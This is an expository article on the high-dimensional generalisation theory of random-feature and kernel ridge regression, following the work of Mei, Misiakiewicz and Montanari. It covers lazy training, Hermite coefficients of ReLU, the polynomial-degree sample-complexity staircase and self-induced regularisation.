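# How random-feature and kernel models generalise in high dimension: the results of Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari

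## The models: wide networks, random features and kernel regression

Random-feature regression and kernel regression are two ways of fitting a function to examples. Random-feature regression passes each input through many randomly chosen nonlinear functions and then fits a weighted sum of their outputs. Kernel regression is its limit as the number of random functions goes to infinity. Both methods predate the current wave of deep learning, but they drew new attention around 2018 because a very wide neural network whose weights hardly change during training computes almost the same function as one of these models. Between 2019 and 2022, Song Mei, Theodor Misiakiewicz, Andrea Montanari and several co-authors worked out how accurately these models predict when the inputs have many coordinates and there are also many examples and random functions.

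The puzzle behind this work comes from an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained an image classifier with 1,649,402 weights on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. Without any added regularisation, the network classified all the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. When they trained the same network on random labels, it still reached 100% on the training images but only 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would give. Classical guarantees bound the test error by the training error plus a measure of how rich the class of functions is. This class is rich enough to fit random labels, so these bounds don't explain why the network did well on the test images when trained on the true labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's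 razor* (2026) still presents the puzzle this way, arguing that a simple class could not have fit the random labels as this one did.

Kernel machines can also interpolate, that is, fit the training labels exactly, and still predict well on new data, although they have neither depth nor learned features. In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) found this on six real data sets and two synthetic ones, even after they had corrupted many of the labels. Kernels and deep networks may succeed for different reasons, but kernel models are a good place to start because they already show the puzzle and we can write their solution in one line.

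Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, wanted a formula for the test error, the mean squared difference between the fitted function and the true one on a fresh input. It would depend on the input dimension d, the number of samples n, the number of random functions or neurons N, the strength of the penalty on large coefficients, the model's built-in notion of similarity, and the target function. They broke this into smaller questions. How does the error of kernel regression fall with n, for a given target? How large must N be before random features do as well? And when is it best to drop the penalty and interpolate?

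### A network and its first-order expansion

Take a network with a single hidden layer of N neurons:

f(x) = Σ_i a_i σ(⟨w_i, x⟩), with i running from 1 to N.

Here x is an input with d coordinates, w_i is the weight vector of neuron i, ⟨w_i, x⟩ is their inner product, σ is a fixed nonlinear function called the activation, and a_i is the neuron's output weight. The most common activation is ReLU, σ(u) = max(u, 0). Before training, all the weights are random.

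Suppose training moves each a_i to a_i + u_i and each w_i to w_i + v_i. The derivative of f with respect to a_i is σ(⟨w_i, x⟩), and its derivative with respect to w_i is a_i σ′(⟨w_i, x⟩) x. To first order in the moves, then,

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σ_i u_i σ(⟨w_i, x⟩) + Σ_i a_i ⟨v_i, x⟩ σ′(⟨w_i, x⟩),

where f₀ is the network at its random start. The right-hand side is still nonlinear in x but linear in the unknowns u_i and v_i, so fitting it is ordinary linear regression on unusual features.

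In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) call the first sum the random-feature part and the second the neural-tangent part. The random-feature part has N coefficients and the neural-tangent part has Nd, so for d = 100 and N = 1,000 they have 1,000 and 100,000 respectively. Many authors use "neural tangent" for both sums together. The leftover term f₀ vanishes if the neurons start in pairs with equal w and opposite a.

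A wide network stays near this expansion because training can spread a change in the output over many neurons, each of which moves only a little. Suppose the sum has a factor 1/√N in front, so that the output starts at order one, and training has to change the prediction at some input by 1. If each of the N output weights moves by about 1/√N in the right direction, the total change is about N × (1/√N) × (1/√N) = 1. The same count works for the first-layer weights. The terms that the expansion leaves out are quadratic in these moves, so each neuron contributes about (1/√N) × (1/N), and all of them together about 1/√N. As the network gets wider, the individual moves therefore shrink and the linear approximation improves. Researchers call this lazy training.

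With n inputs to fit at once the moves interfere with one another, and N has to grow with n. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, give a sufficient condition. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the n predictions with respect to all the weights, taken at the start, let J⁺ be its pseudoinverse, and let L measure how fast J changes as the weights move. If

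L ≤ 1 / (4 ‖J⁺(y − f₀)‖ ‖J⁺‖),

where y − f₀ lists the initial errors, then the full nonlinear network has an exact fit to the data close to the one that the linear model gives. The factor ‖J⁺(y − f₀)‖ is the length of the shortest move that fits the data in the linear model, so the condition compares curvature with the distance to travel.

Whether a network trains lazily depends on the scale of its output as well as its width. In the lecture slides *Overparametrized models*, Montanari (2025) states a theorem due to Chizat and Bach and to Oymak and Soltanolkotabi for networks whose output is multiplied by a factor γ. The theorem guarantees lazy training when γ is at least a constant times n/√(Nd). With γ = 1, the guarantee requires the number of weights, Nd, to be at least of order n², although Montanari thinks that order n is probably enough. A larger γ produces lazy training at a smaller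 width, and a small γ can prevent it even in a very wide network. The accuracy of the linear expansion therefore depends on how the network is set up, and whether it describes the networks people train in practice is a separate, partly experimental question.

### Random features and the kernel behind them

Most of the theory concerns only the first sum, which is the random-feature model. This model is a two-layer network in which the w_i stay at their random values and only the output weights are trained. The sum describes that network exactly, without any expansion. Rahimi and Recht proposed the model in 2008 as a substitute for kernel methods that requires less computation. It is less directly relevant to networks that train both layers. Misiakiewicz and Montanari note that fitting both sums of the expansion comes very close to fitting the neural-tangent part alone, so ideally one would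 study the neural-tangent model, and the random-feature model is a simpler model related to it.

In general notation, write σ(x; θ) for a random feature with parameters θ; for the network above, θ is the vector w. Draw θ_1, …, θ_N independently from a fixed distribution and set

f(x; a) = (1/N) Σ_i a_i σ(x; θ_i).

The data are pairs (x_k, y_k) with y_k = f⋆(x_k) + noise, where f⋆ is the target function and the noise has mean zero and variance τ². Random-feature ridge regression chooses the coefficients a that minimise

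Σ_k (y_k − f(x_k; a))² + (λ/N) Σ_i a_i².

The number λ is the ridge. When the model can fit the data exactly, letting λ go to 0 gives the interpolating solution with the smallest coefficients. Gradient descent started from a = 0 ends at the same solution, so results about ridge regression also cover training without an explicit penalty.

This minimisation has a closed-form answer, and the features enter it only through averages of products:

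H_N(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ_i σ(x; θ_i) σ(x′; θ_i).

The fitted function is a weighted sum of the functions H_N(x, x_k), one for each training point, with weights (H_N + λI)⁻¹ y, where H_N inside the bracket stands for the n × n table of values between training points. A function such as H_N, which scores the similarity of two inputs, is a kernel. This one is random, because the θ_i are. As N grows, the law of large numbers carries it to its mean,

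H(x, x′) = the average of σ(x; θ) σ(x′; θ) over θ,

and the same formula with H in place of H_N is kernel ridge regression. The case N = ∞ of random-feature regression is therefore a kernel method with a fixed, known kernel.

For ReLU the average is explicit. If inputs have length √d and the weights are Gaussian with variance 1/d per coordinate, H depends only on t = ⟨x, x′⟩/d, the cosine of the angle between the inputs:

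H = [√(1 − t²) + t(π − arccos t)] / (2π).

The limiting kernel equals 1/2 for identical inputs and 1/(2π) for perpendicular ones. The law of large numbers gives convergence to this kernel for one pair of inputs at a time, so it doesn't establish how large N must be before the fitted functions agree. That question is harder because it amounts to studying kernel regression with a random kernel.

### Eigenvalues and eigenfunctions

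A kernel resembles a symmetric matrix with a row and a column for every possible input, and it splits up in the same way. For a given distribution of inputs there are functions ψ_1, ψ_2, …, each with mean square 1 and mutually orthogonal (the average of ψ_i ψ_j is zero when i and j differ), and numbers s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ … ≥ 0, such that

H(x, x′) = Σ_j s_j ψ_j(x) ψ_j(x′).

The ψ_j are the eigenfunctions and the s_j the eigenvalues.

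A small case shows what they look like. Let inputs have two coordinates, each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely, and take the kernel H(x, x′) = (1 + ⟨x, x′⟩/2)². Multiplying out, and using the fact that every squared coordinate equals 1, gives

H(x, x′) = 3/2 + x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′ + ½ (x₁x₂)(x₁′x₂′).

The eigenfunctions are the constant 1, the coordinates x₁ and x₂, and the product x₁x₂, with eigenvalues 3/2, 1, 1 and 1/2 respectively. These depend on the data distribution as well as the kernel. If the four inputs were not equally likely, x₁x₂ would no longer be orthogonal to the other three functions, and the same kernel would have different eigenfunctions and eigenvalues.

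The eigenvalues determine how heavily each function is penalised. Kernel ridge regression chooses the function f = Σ_j c_j ψ_j that minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ Σ_j c_j²/s_j. In the example, a coefficient c on the product x₁x₂ adds 2λc² to the penalty, twice as much as the same coefficient on x₁. Relatively little data is enough to fit the coefficients of functions with large eigenvalues, but the penalty keeps the coefficients of functions with small eigenvalues near zero until there is much more data.

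### Hermite coefficients of an activation

For a network, the eigenvalues come from the activation σ. When the input x has length √d and the weight vector w is a random unit vector, the activation's input ⟨w, x⟩ is close to a standard Gaussian variable G for large d. This makes it natural to expand σ in the normalised Hermite polynomials, which are orthonormal under the Gaussian distribution: h₀ = 1, h₁(g) = g, h₂(g) = (g² − 1)/√2, and so on. The k-th Hermite coefficient of σ, written μ_k, is the mean of σ(G) h_k(G).

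For ReLU the first two are quick to compute. The mean of max(G, 0) is μ₀ = 1/√(2π), about 0.399. The mean of G·max(G, 0) is half the variance of G, so μ₁ = 1/2. The mean square of max(G, 0) is also 1/2, and after subtracting μ₀² and μ₁² there remains

μ⋆² = 1/2 − 1/(2π) − 1/4 = 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091.

This is the part of the activation's variance that no linear function of G accounts for. Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, study the case in which n, N and d are all of the same order. Their formula for this case depends on the activation only through μ₀, μ₁ and μ⋆.

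The higher coefficients matter once n is much larger than d. *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (2024) lists them for ReLU. They are zero for every odd k from 3 on, and for even k they shrink like k^(−5/4). The coefficient for k = 2 has square 1/(4π), about 0.080, which is about 88% of μ⋆². Because the coefficient for k = 3 is zero, a random-feature model with plain ReLU cannot fit the purely cubic part of a target when the data are spread evenly over a sphere, however many samples it has. Ghorbani and colleagues avoided this problem in their simulations by using the shifted activation max(u − 0.5, 0).

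The link to eigenvalues is simplest on the sphere, where the eigenfunctions are polynomials and all those of the same degree k share one eigenvalue. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) states that this eigenvalue times the number of eigenfunctions of degree k approaches μ_k² as d grows. With ReLU and d = 100, the 100 linear eigenfunctions have a total weight of 1/4, about 0.0025 each, and the 5,049 quadratic ones have a total weight of 0.080, about 0.000016 each. The eigenvalues fall with degree mainly because the number of polynomials rises. There are roughly d^k/k! of degree k, so each extra degree divides the eigenvalue by something of order d.

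### What grows, and how fast

Classical theory keeps d fixed and lets n or N grow. Ghorbani and colleagues cite a typical result for two-layer networks: the worst-case squared error over functions with r derivatives falls as N^(−r/(d−1)), times a constant whose dependence on d is unspecified. For d = 100, r = 2 and a million neurons, N^(−r/(d−1)) is about 0.76, so the bound is almost uninformative. In the newer work d grows too, in one of two ways.

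In the proportional regime, n/d and N/d approach fixed numbers, as with d = 100, n = 300 and N = 500. Mei and Montanari derive the exact error curve for this regime, including its peak at N = n (the "double descent" curve), but the formula is complicated.

In the polynomial regime, n and N grow as powers of d. Write n = d^κ; with d = 100, κ = 1.5 means 1,000 samples and κ = 2.5 means 100,000. The results are much simpler than in the proportional regime, but they don't cover sample sizes at whole powers of d. The theorems of Ghorbani and colleagues require n to lie between d^(ℓ+δ) and d^(ℓ+1−δ), for a whole number ℓ and some small δ > 0. The proportional regime describes the first of the excluded points, κ = 1, in finer detail.

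Mei and colleagues also depart from the older theory by computing the error for each given target, from above and from below, whereas classical bounds usually concern the worst function in some class. The lower bound is needed to show that a kernel method fails on a particular function that a trained network learns, and that comparison was one of the reasons for the work.

### The main papers

The dates below are those of first release. The journal versions of the two papers led by Mei came out in 2022.

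- 2018: Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), showed that the kernel of an infinitely wide network stays constant during training.
- 2019: Ghorbani and colleagues, namely Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, found which polynomials the linearised models can fit when either n or N is infinite.
- 2019: Mei and Montanari computed the exact error of random-feature regression in the proportional regime.
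- 2020: Ghorbani, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari extended the 2019 results to data that vary more in some directions than in others.
- 2020: Montanari and Zhong compared neural-tangent models of finite width with their infinite-width kernel.
- 2021: Mei and colleagues treated finite n and N together, under general conditions on the kernel.
- 2021: Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, in *Deep learning* (2021), surveyed the field, including how a model can fit noise without harm.
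- 2022: Misiakiewicz, and separately Xiao and Pennington and Hu and Lu, filled the gaps at whole powers of d.
- 2022: Cheng and Montanari gave an error formula for ridge regression that also covers infinitely many features.
- 2024: Misiakiewicz and Saeed proved error formulas for kernel ridge regression at finite sample sizes.
- 2025: *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) examined a common shortcut, the replacement of random features by Gaussian variables, at sizes of order d².
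- 2026: Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, in *Large Dimensional Kernel Ridge Regression* (2026), carried results from the sphere over to product kernels.
- 2026: *Learning between the peaks* (2026) derived the error for data whose variances follow a power law.

These papers do not agree on symbols. The table gives the notation used from here on, with the main variants.

| Symbol | Meaning | Elsewhere |
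|---|---|---|
| λ | ridge, added to the plain sum of squared errors | Mei and Montanari divide the sum by n and rescale the penalty |
| s_j | j-th largest eigenvalue of the kernel | λ_j² in Mei and colleagues |
| τ² | variance of the label noise | σ_ε² in Mei and colleagues |
| ν | effective ridge: the total penalty per sample that the fitted model behaves as if it had, which exceeds λ/n because small eigenvalues add to it | λ_* in Misiakiewicz and Montanari |
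| κ | exponent in n = d^κ | often a whole number ℓ plus a remainder |

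## How many samples each polynomial degree costs

Kernel regression is easiest to analyse when the inputs have no preferred direction. Ghorbani and colleagues take inputs that are uniform on the sphere of radius √d in d dimensions, and a kernel H that depends on two inputs only through their cosine t = ⟨x, x′⟩/d, so rotating both inputs together leaves it unchanged. The target f⋆ can be any function with a finite mean square. It splits into orthogonal parts: a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. Here ‖P_k f⋆‖² is the mean square of the degree-k part, and ‖P_{>ℓ} f⋆‖² is the total over all degrees above ℓ.

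Their main result on kernels covers sample sizes between d^(ℓ+δ) and d^(ℓ+1−δ), for a whole number ℓ and a small δ > 0. With probability approaching 1 as d grows, kernel ridge regression has

test error = ‖P_{>ℓ} f⋆‖² + a vanishing fraction of (‖f⋆‖² + τ²).

The method learns only the best degree-ℓ polynomial approximation to the target. With d = 100 and 1,000 samples, this is the best linear approximation. The formula holds for every ridge λ from 0 up to a constant, so interpolating noisy labels does not increase the test error in this limit. This is because the high-degree part of the kernel already acts as a ridge.

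### Counting the harmonics

By symmetry, the eigenfunctions of a rotation-invariant kernel on the sphere are the spherical harmonics. A spherical harmonic of degree k is a polynomial of degree k on the sphere that is orthogonal to every polynomial of lower degree. Examples are x₁ (degree 1), x₁x₂ and x₁² − x₂² (degree 2), and, for large d, approximately x₁³ − 3x₁ (degree 3). Rotating a harmonic gives another of the same degree, and no smaller nonzero subspace of the harmonics of one degree is closed under all rotations. All harmonics of degree k therefore share a single eigenvalue, written s(k) here.

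The number of independent harmonics of degree k is

B(k) = [(2k + d − 2)/k] × C(k + d − 3, k − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For large d this is close to d^k/k!.

For random features, s(k)B(k) approaches μ_k², so s(k) is at most of order d^(−k). Ghorbani and colleagues find the same order for any smooth rotation-invariant kernel, where the leading term of s(k) is the k-th derivative of H at t = 0, divided by d^k.

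We now compare n with these numbers. Each polynomial degree adds its own term to the n × n matrix of kernel values between training points. Misiakiewicz and Montanari sketch the argument in two steps.

When n is much larger than B(k), the degree-k harmonics remain nearly orthogonal when their products are averaged over the n samples instead of the whole sphere. Their part of the kernel matrix then has B(k) eigenvalues of about n·s(k), which is of order n/d^k and therefore large. The degrees with B(k) much larger than n together add roughly a constant multiple of the identity matrix. At n = d^(ℓ+δ), the smallest eigenvalues from the degrees up to ℓ are of order d^δ, while the identity term is of order 1, so the regression recovers those parts of the target with almost no shrinkage.

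Each degree above ℓ has more unknown coefficients than there are samples. All the coefficients within a degree have the same eigenvalue, so the kernel gives no extra weight to the few that are nonzero in the target. The regression spreads its fit thinly over all of them, and its prediction in these degrees is close to zero.

### A target in 50 dimensions

Mei and colleagues illustrate the theory with an example in which d = 50 and the labels have no noise. The target is a fourth-degree polynomial of ⟨v, x⟩, where v is a fixed direction. Degrees 1 to 4 contribute 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 of its variance. The table lists these shares beside the counts.

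| Degree k | Harmonics B(k) | d^k | Share of variance | Predicted error once n is well past B(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1,274 | 2,500 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 22,050 | 125,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 291,550 | 6,250,000 | 0.1 | 0 |

The error starts at 1, when the model explains none of the variance, and falls in steps, with plateaus at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Learning the last tenth of the variance takes about thirteen times as many samples as learning the tenth before it. A fourth-degree polynomial in one variable has only five coefficients, so someone who knew v could find them from a handful of noise-free samples, but the kernel treats v like any other direction.

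At this dimension, the counts are a much better guide than the powers of d, which are about k! times too large. The theorem concerns only exponents, so it is consistent with both.

Mei and colleagues ran this example with random features instead of the exact kernel, using the shifted activation max(u − 0.5, 0) and no ridge. They averaged ten runs for each of many pairs of n and N. The error was still clearly above zero when n and N were both near d³, or 125,000. This fits the table, because at that size the model has not yet fitted the fourth-degree part.

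Near a count the curve need not come down smoothly. When n divided by d^ℓ/ℓ! approaches a fixed number, Misiakiewicz and Montanari give the error as

‖P_ℓ f⋆‖² · b + (‖P_{>ℓ} f⋆‖² + τ²) · v + ‖P_{>ℓ} f⋆‖².

Here b is the share of the degree-ℓ part that the fit still misses, and v measures how much noise enters the fit. Both depend on that ratio and on the ridge relative to the weight of degree ℓ in the kernel. The middle term adds the higher-degree parts of the target to τ² because they act as label noise when the model cannot fit them. The error can rise to a peak before it falls if the relative ridge is small, or if ‖P_ℓ f⋆‖² is small compared with ‖P_{>ℓ} f⋆‖² + τ². In the example, the ratio of these last two quantities is 0.67 at degree 1, 2 at degree 2 and 1 at degree 3, so by this measure the conditions for a peak are most favourable near n = 50.

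Mei and colleagues prove that the staircase also occurs on the hypercube, where every coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The degree-k eigenfunctions there are the products of k different coordinates, and there are C(d, k) of them. For d = 50, the counts for degrees 1 to 4 are 50, 1,225, 19,600 and 230,300, not far from those on the sphere. Learning x₁x₂x₃ therefore takes about d³/6 samples, although it involves only three coordinates. Beyond degree d/2 the counts shrink again, reaching one at degree d, so they don't guarantee that the eigenvalues of the very highest degrees are small. The hypercube result needs the extra assumption that they are, which rules out activations that oscillate extremely fast.

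### Neurons in place of samples

Ghorbani and colleagues prove the staircase in two cases. The first is the case above, with unlimited width and n samples. In the second, the data are unlimited and the model has N random neurons, so the error depends only on how well the best weighted sum of those neurons approximates the target. For N between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), again with a small margin, the random-feature error is also ‖P_{>ℓ} f⋆‖².

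The two cases are nearly the same theorem. With N neurons, the fit is a combination of N functions σ(⟨w_i, x⟩) with random directions w_i. With n samples, it is a combination of n functions H(x, x_i), where the training inputs x_i are also random directions. Replacing the first set of functions with the second turns the lower bound on the error for neurons into the lower bound for samples. Ghorbani and colleagues conjectured that when n and N are both finite, the smaller of the two determines the polynomial degree the model can fit. Mei and colleagues later proved this for n and N that differ by a power of d.

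Neural-tangent features can fit polynomials one degree higher than random features with the same number of neurons, because each neuron has d parameters instead of one. If N is between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), the model has between d^(ℓ+1) and d^(ℓ+2) parameters, which is enough for every polynomial of degree ℓ + 1 but too few for degree ℓ + 2. With d = 100 and N = 1,000, random features fit only the linear part, while the 100,000 neural-tangent parameters are enough for the 5,049 quadratic harmonics but not the 171,600 cubic ones.

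In simulations by Ghorbani and colleagues, random features did no better than a constant prediction on a quadratic target, in any of four dimensions from 20 to 100. The target was the sum of the squares of half the coordinates minus the sum of the squares of the other half. Neural-tangent features did better on it at d = 30 and d = 50, and their error appeared to approach zero as n grew. But they did no better than a constant on a cubic target, the sum of x_i³ − 3x_i over all coordinates.

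The neural tangent model's extra degree is an advantage when the two models have the same number of neurons. It disappears when they have the same number of parameters, and also at infinite width, where both become rotation-invariant kernels and the sample size n alone determines the degree. With equal numbers of parameters, the neural tangent model still needs less computation. A prediction takes about p operations with p neural tangent parameters, but about pd with p random features, because each feature needs its own inner product with the input.

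### The odd degrees that plain ReLU misses

The zero Hermite coefficients of plain ReLU at odd degrees from 3 upwards come from a symmetry. The function splits as

max(u, 0) = u/2 + |u|/2,

a linear function plus an even one. Harmonics of odd degree change sign when x becomes −x, so their average against |⟨w, x⟩| is zero. Those of degree 3 and above are also orthogonal to the linear part. Every ReLU neuron is therefore exactly orthogonal to all harmonics of degree 3, 5, 7 and so on, and so is every weighted sum of such neurons, for any N and any n. In the 50-dimensional example the cubic tenth of the variance would never go away: the error would stay at 0.2 after n passed 22,050, and it would end at 0.1 instead of 0.

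Training the first layer in the linearised model doesn't help. A neural-tangent feature is a linear function of x times the derivative of ReLU, which equals ½ plus half the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. The ½ term gives a linear function of x, and the sign term gives an even one.

A shift breaks this symmetry. For max(u − u₀, 0), integrating by parts twice gives the Hermite coefficients for k ≥ 2 as

μ_k = φ(u₀) h_{k−2}(u₀) / √(k(k−1)),

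where φ is the standard Gaussian density and h_{k−2} is a normalised Hermite polynomial. For k = 3 this equals φ(u₀)u₀/√6, which is zero without a shift and 0.072 at u₀ = 0.5. Ghorbani and colleagues note that almost every non-zero shift behaves the same way. The exceptions are the zeros of the Hermite polynomials: at u₀ = 1, for example, the coefficient for k = 4 vanishes.

Giving each neuron a trainable offset has a similar effect in the neural-tangent model. The offsets add (π − arccos t)/(2π) to the kernel, a term whose power series has a constant and every odd power of t. *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials* (2026) uses a tangent kernel with this same term, and the harmonics of every degree are eigenfunctions of that kernel with non-zero eigenvalues.

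### A limit on every kernel method

No choice of loss function, ridge or rotation-invariant kernel improves on the staircase. A general kernel method keeps the penalty of kernel ridge regression but may replace the squared error with another loss, as support vector machines do. Whatever the loss, the representer theorem shows that the solution is a weighted sum of the n functions H(x, x_i). To see why, split any function into such a sum and a remainder that is orthogonal to all such sums in the inner product that defines the penalty. The remainder is zero at every training point, so it adds to the penalty without changing the losses, and the minimiser therefore has no remainder.

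Mei and colleagues then suppose that the n weights are chosen optimally, with full knowledge of the target. The error is still at least the variance of the target beyond the first m eigenfunctions, up to a vanishing correction. The cut-off m can be any point beyond which far more than n eigenvalues have similar size, subject to conditions on the kernel and the data. On the sphere, m falls after the last harmonic of degree ℓ.

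The calculation for the sphere, in the form that Ghorbani and colleagues give it, shows why the choice of kernel doesn't matter:

1. Take the part of the target above degree ℓ and its inner product with H(x, x_i). On average over x_i, the square of this inner product is at most the largest s(k)² with k > ℓ, times ‖P_{>ℓ} f⋆‖².
2. The part of H(x, x_i) above degree ℓ has mean square Σ s(k)²B(k), summed over k > ℓ. For different samples these parts are nearly orthogonal.
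3. Orthogonal functions capture a variance equal to the sum of their squared inner products with the target, divided by their own mean square. The captured fraction of ‖P_{>ℓ} f⋆‖² is thus at most about

n · max s(k)² / Σ s(k)²B(k) ≤ n / B(ℓ+1).

The last step uses only the fact that B(k) never decreases with k. The eigenvalues cancel, so even a kernel built entirely from cubic harmonics would need about d³/6 samples to learn a cubic. Most of the proof is devoted to the near-orthogonality in step 2. For d = 50, the degree-3 parts of two samples typically have a cosine of about 0.007, and the proof must show that the combined effect of these many small overlaps stays small while n is well below d³.

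The plateaus may slope noticeably at moderate dimension. With d = 50 and n = 300, the bound allows ideal weights to capture nearly a quarter of the quadratic part (300/1,274), so the real curve may not stay at the constant 0.6 that the limit theory gives.

The same limit applies to deep networks if they train lazily. In a fully connected network with independent Gaussian starting weights, rotating the inputs has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights, which doesn't change their distribution. The resulting kernel is therefore rotation-invariant at any depth. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that such a network cannot improve on a constant prediction for x₁³ − 3x₁, a function of one coordinate, until n is close to d³. Misiakiewicz and Montanari conclude that depth does not appear to play an important role for fully connected networks in this regime.

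A general high-degree polynomial takes many samples to learn by any method, not only by kernels. A cubic in d variables has about d³/6 coefficients, and any method must estimate them from the data. *Shallow Neural Networks Learn Low-Degree Spherical Polynomials with Feature Learning* (2025) cites a lower bound showing that no estimator can guarantee an error below order d^ℓ/n from n samples over a class of degree-ℓ polynomials on the sphere. Kernel methods do waste samples when the target has extra structure, such as dependence on one direction, because they still need as many samples as they would for a general polynomial of the same degree.

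The staircase formula is exact only up to a correction that is a vanishing fraction of the total variance. If the high-degree parts of the target shrink as d grows, the formula shows that the error tends to zero but not how fast. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms*, derive the rate for such smoother targets, with noisy labels and n of order d^κ. Below a smoothness threshold that depends on κ, lowering the ridge from its best value to zero keeps the error at the best order that any method can guarantee. Above the threshold, some ridge values in that range give an error larger by a power of d. The choice of ridge therefore affects the rate for very smooth targets, even though the plateaus are the same for every small λ.

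## Why kernel regression shrinks some components and ignores others

The staircase on the sphere is a special case of a theorem that covers many other kernels and data distributions. It is Theorem 5 in the journal version of Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari's *Generalization error of random feature and kernel methods* (2022) and Theorem 4 in the 2021 preprint. The theorem gives the fraction of each eigenfunction that kernel ridge regression recovers from n samples. Its proof also shows why the method behaves as if it had a ridge even when λ is 0.

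A rough calculation in their introduction partly explains this. Suppose n is so large that sample averages equal population averages. Kernel ridge regression then multiplies the target's coefficient on each eigenfunction ψ_j by s_j/(s_j + λ/n). At λ = 0 every factor is 1, which wrongly implies that the regression recovers any target exactly. The error comes from treating infinitely many eigenfunctions as orthogonal over the sample. A function's values at n inputs form a vector with n entries, and at most n such vectors can be mutually orthogonal. The remaining eigenfunctions must overlap, and the correct formula includes their effect as an addition to λ.

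### Two parts of the kernel matrix

Let H stand for the n × n table of kernel values between training inputs. Choose a cut-off m well below n. Let Ψ be the n × m matrix whose columns list the values of ψ_1, …, ψ_m at the training inputs, and let D be the diagonal matrix with entries s_1, …, s_m. Then

H = ΨDΨᵀ + R, where R_ik = Σ_{j>m} s_j ψ_j(x_i) ψ_j(x_k).

The remainder R is the sum of the contributions from all eigenfunctions after the first m. The claim is that R is close to T times the identity matrix, where T = Σ_{j>m} s_j is the sum of the small eigenvalues.

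The i-th diagonal entry of R is Σ_{j>m} s_j ψ_j(x_i)². Each ψ_j² has mean 1, so each entry has mean T. On the sphere, every diagonal entry equals T exactly, because the squares of all the harmonics of one degree add up to the same number at every point. For other data, the theorem assumes that the diagonal entries are all close to T.

The off-diagonal products ψ_j(x_i)ψ_j(x_k) take both signs and largely cancel, so a typical off-diagonal entry has size √(Σ_{j>m} s_j²). For the ReLU kernel with d = 50, if the top part contains the constant and the 50 linear functions (m = 51), T is about 0.091 and a typical off-diagonal entry is about 0.0022, a fortieth of T.

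Small entries are not enough, because each row has n − 1 of them and they could add up. The proof has to bound the operator norm of the off-diagonal part, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Mei and colleagues do this in two pieces:

- For eigenfunctions far out in the tail, they simply add up the squares of all n(n − 1) entries. This bound is crude, but the far eigenvalues are so small that it suffices.
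- For eigenfunctions just beyond m the crude bound is useless. In the ReLU case with n = 354 it gives 0.79, nearly nine times T. Mei and colleagues instead divide the samples into two groups and look only at the entries that link one group to the other. Once the inputs in one group are fixed, the rows belonging to the other group are independent random vectors, and standard bounds for matrices with independent rows apply.

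The second bound is roughly n·s_{m+1} + √(n·s_{m+1}·T), up to a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n. It is small compared with T when n is much smaller than T/s_{m+1}. That ratio is roughly the number of eigenfunctions whose eigenvalues are about as large as s_{m+1}, so the remainder resembles the identity when there are many more of these eigenfunctions than samples.

The approximation improves slowly with dimension. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the range of the eigenvalues for matrices of this kind. With ReLU, d = 50 and n = 354, the eigenvalues of R run from about 0.03 to 0.20, compared with T = 0.091. With d = 5,000 and n = d^1.5, the range narrows to about 0.07 to 0.12.

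This kind of splitting is older than the theorem. *A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices* (2025) describes an earlier result that approximates the kernel matrix by combining a constant, a linear part and a multiple of the identity. The 2025 paper develops a general method for such approximations, including those that need higher-degree polynomials.

### The remainder as an extra ridge

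Kernel ridge regression uses the kernel matrix only in the combination H + λI when it computes its weights. Replacing R by T·I gives

H + λI ≈ ΨDΨᵀ + (λ + T)I.

This is the matrix for a regression on only m functions with the larger penalty γ = λ + T. Misiakiewicz and Montanari call the extra term T self-induced regularisation.

With only m functions and many more samples, the regression is easy to solve. Its estimated coefficients are

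ĉ = (ΨᵀΨ + γD⁻¹)⁻¹ Ψᵀy.

Since m is much smaller than n, the first m eigenfunctions remain nearly orthogonal over the sample, so ΨᵀΨ ≈ nI. The labels y contain the learnable part of the target, Ψc, together with the part beyond m and the noise. These last two nearly average out in Ψᵀy/n, which is therefore close to c. Substituting both approximations gives

ĉ_j ≈ [s_j / (s_j + γ/n)] · c_j.

The formula has the same form as the rough calculation, with γ in place of λ. It also gives the exact minimiser of the mean squared distance from f to f⋆ over the whole population, plus γ/n times the kernel penalty Σ_j c_j²/s_j. This objective can be minimised over each coefficient separately, and setting the derivative to zero gives the factor above. Regression on n noisy samples thus behaves like regression on unlimited noiseless data with a larger penalty. To this accuracy, γ/n is the effective ridge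 ν.

The theorem states that for every λ from 0 to T,

test error ≈ Σ_j [1 − s_j/(s_j + γ/n)]² c_j²,

where the sum runs over all the eigenfunctions. The correction is a vanishing fraction of ‖f⋆‖² + τ² plus a slightly higher moment of the target's part beyond m. The fitted function itself is close to the shrunken target, which is a stronger statement than agreement of the errors. Readers who check the formula will find that both versions of the paper omit the square on the norm in the theorem, although the last step of the proof has it.

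The factor depends on how s_j compares with γ/n. The regression keeps 91% of a component's coefficient when s_j is ten times γ/n, half when the two are equal, and 9% when s_j is a tenth of γ/n. More data lowers γ/n, so the regression keeps more of the components with smaller eigenvalues. This version does not require a spectral gap, so the regression may recover some components of the target only in part.

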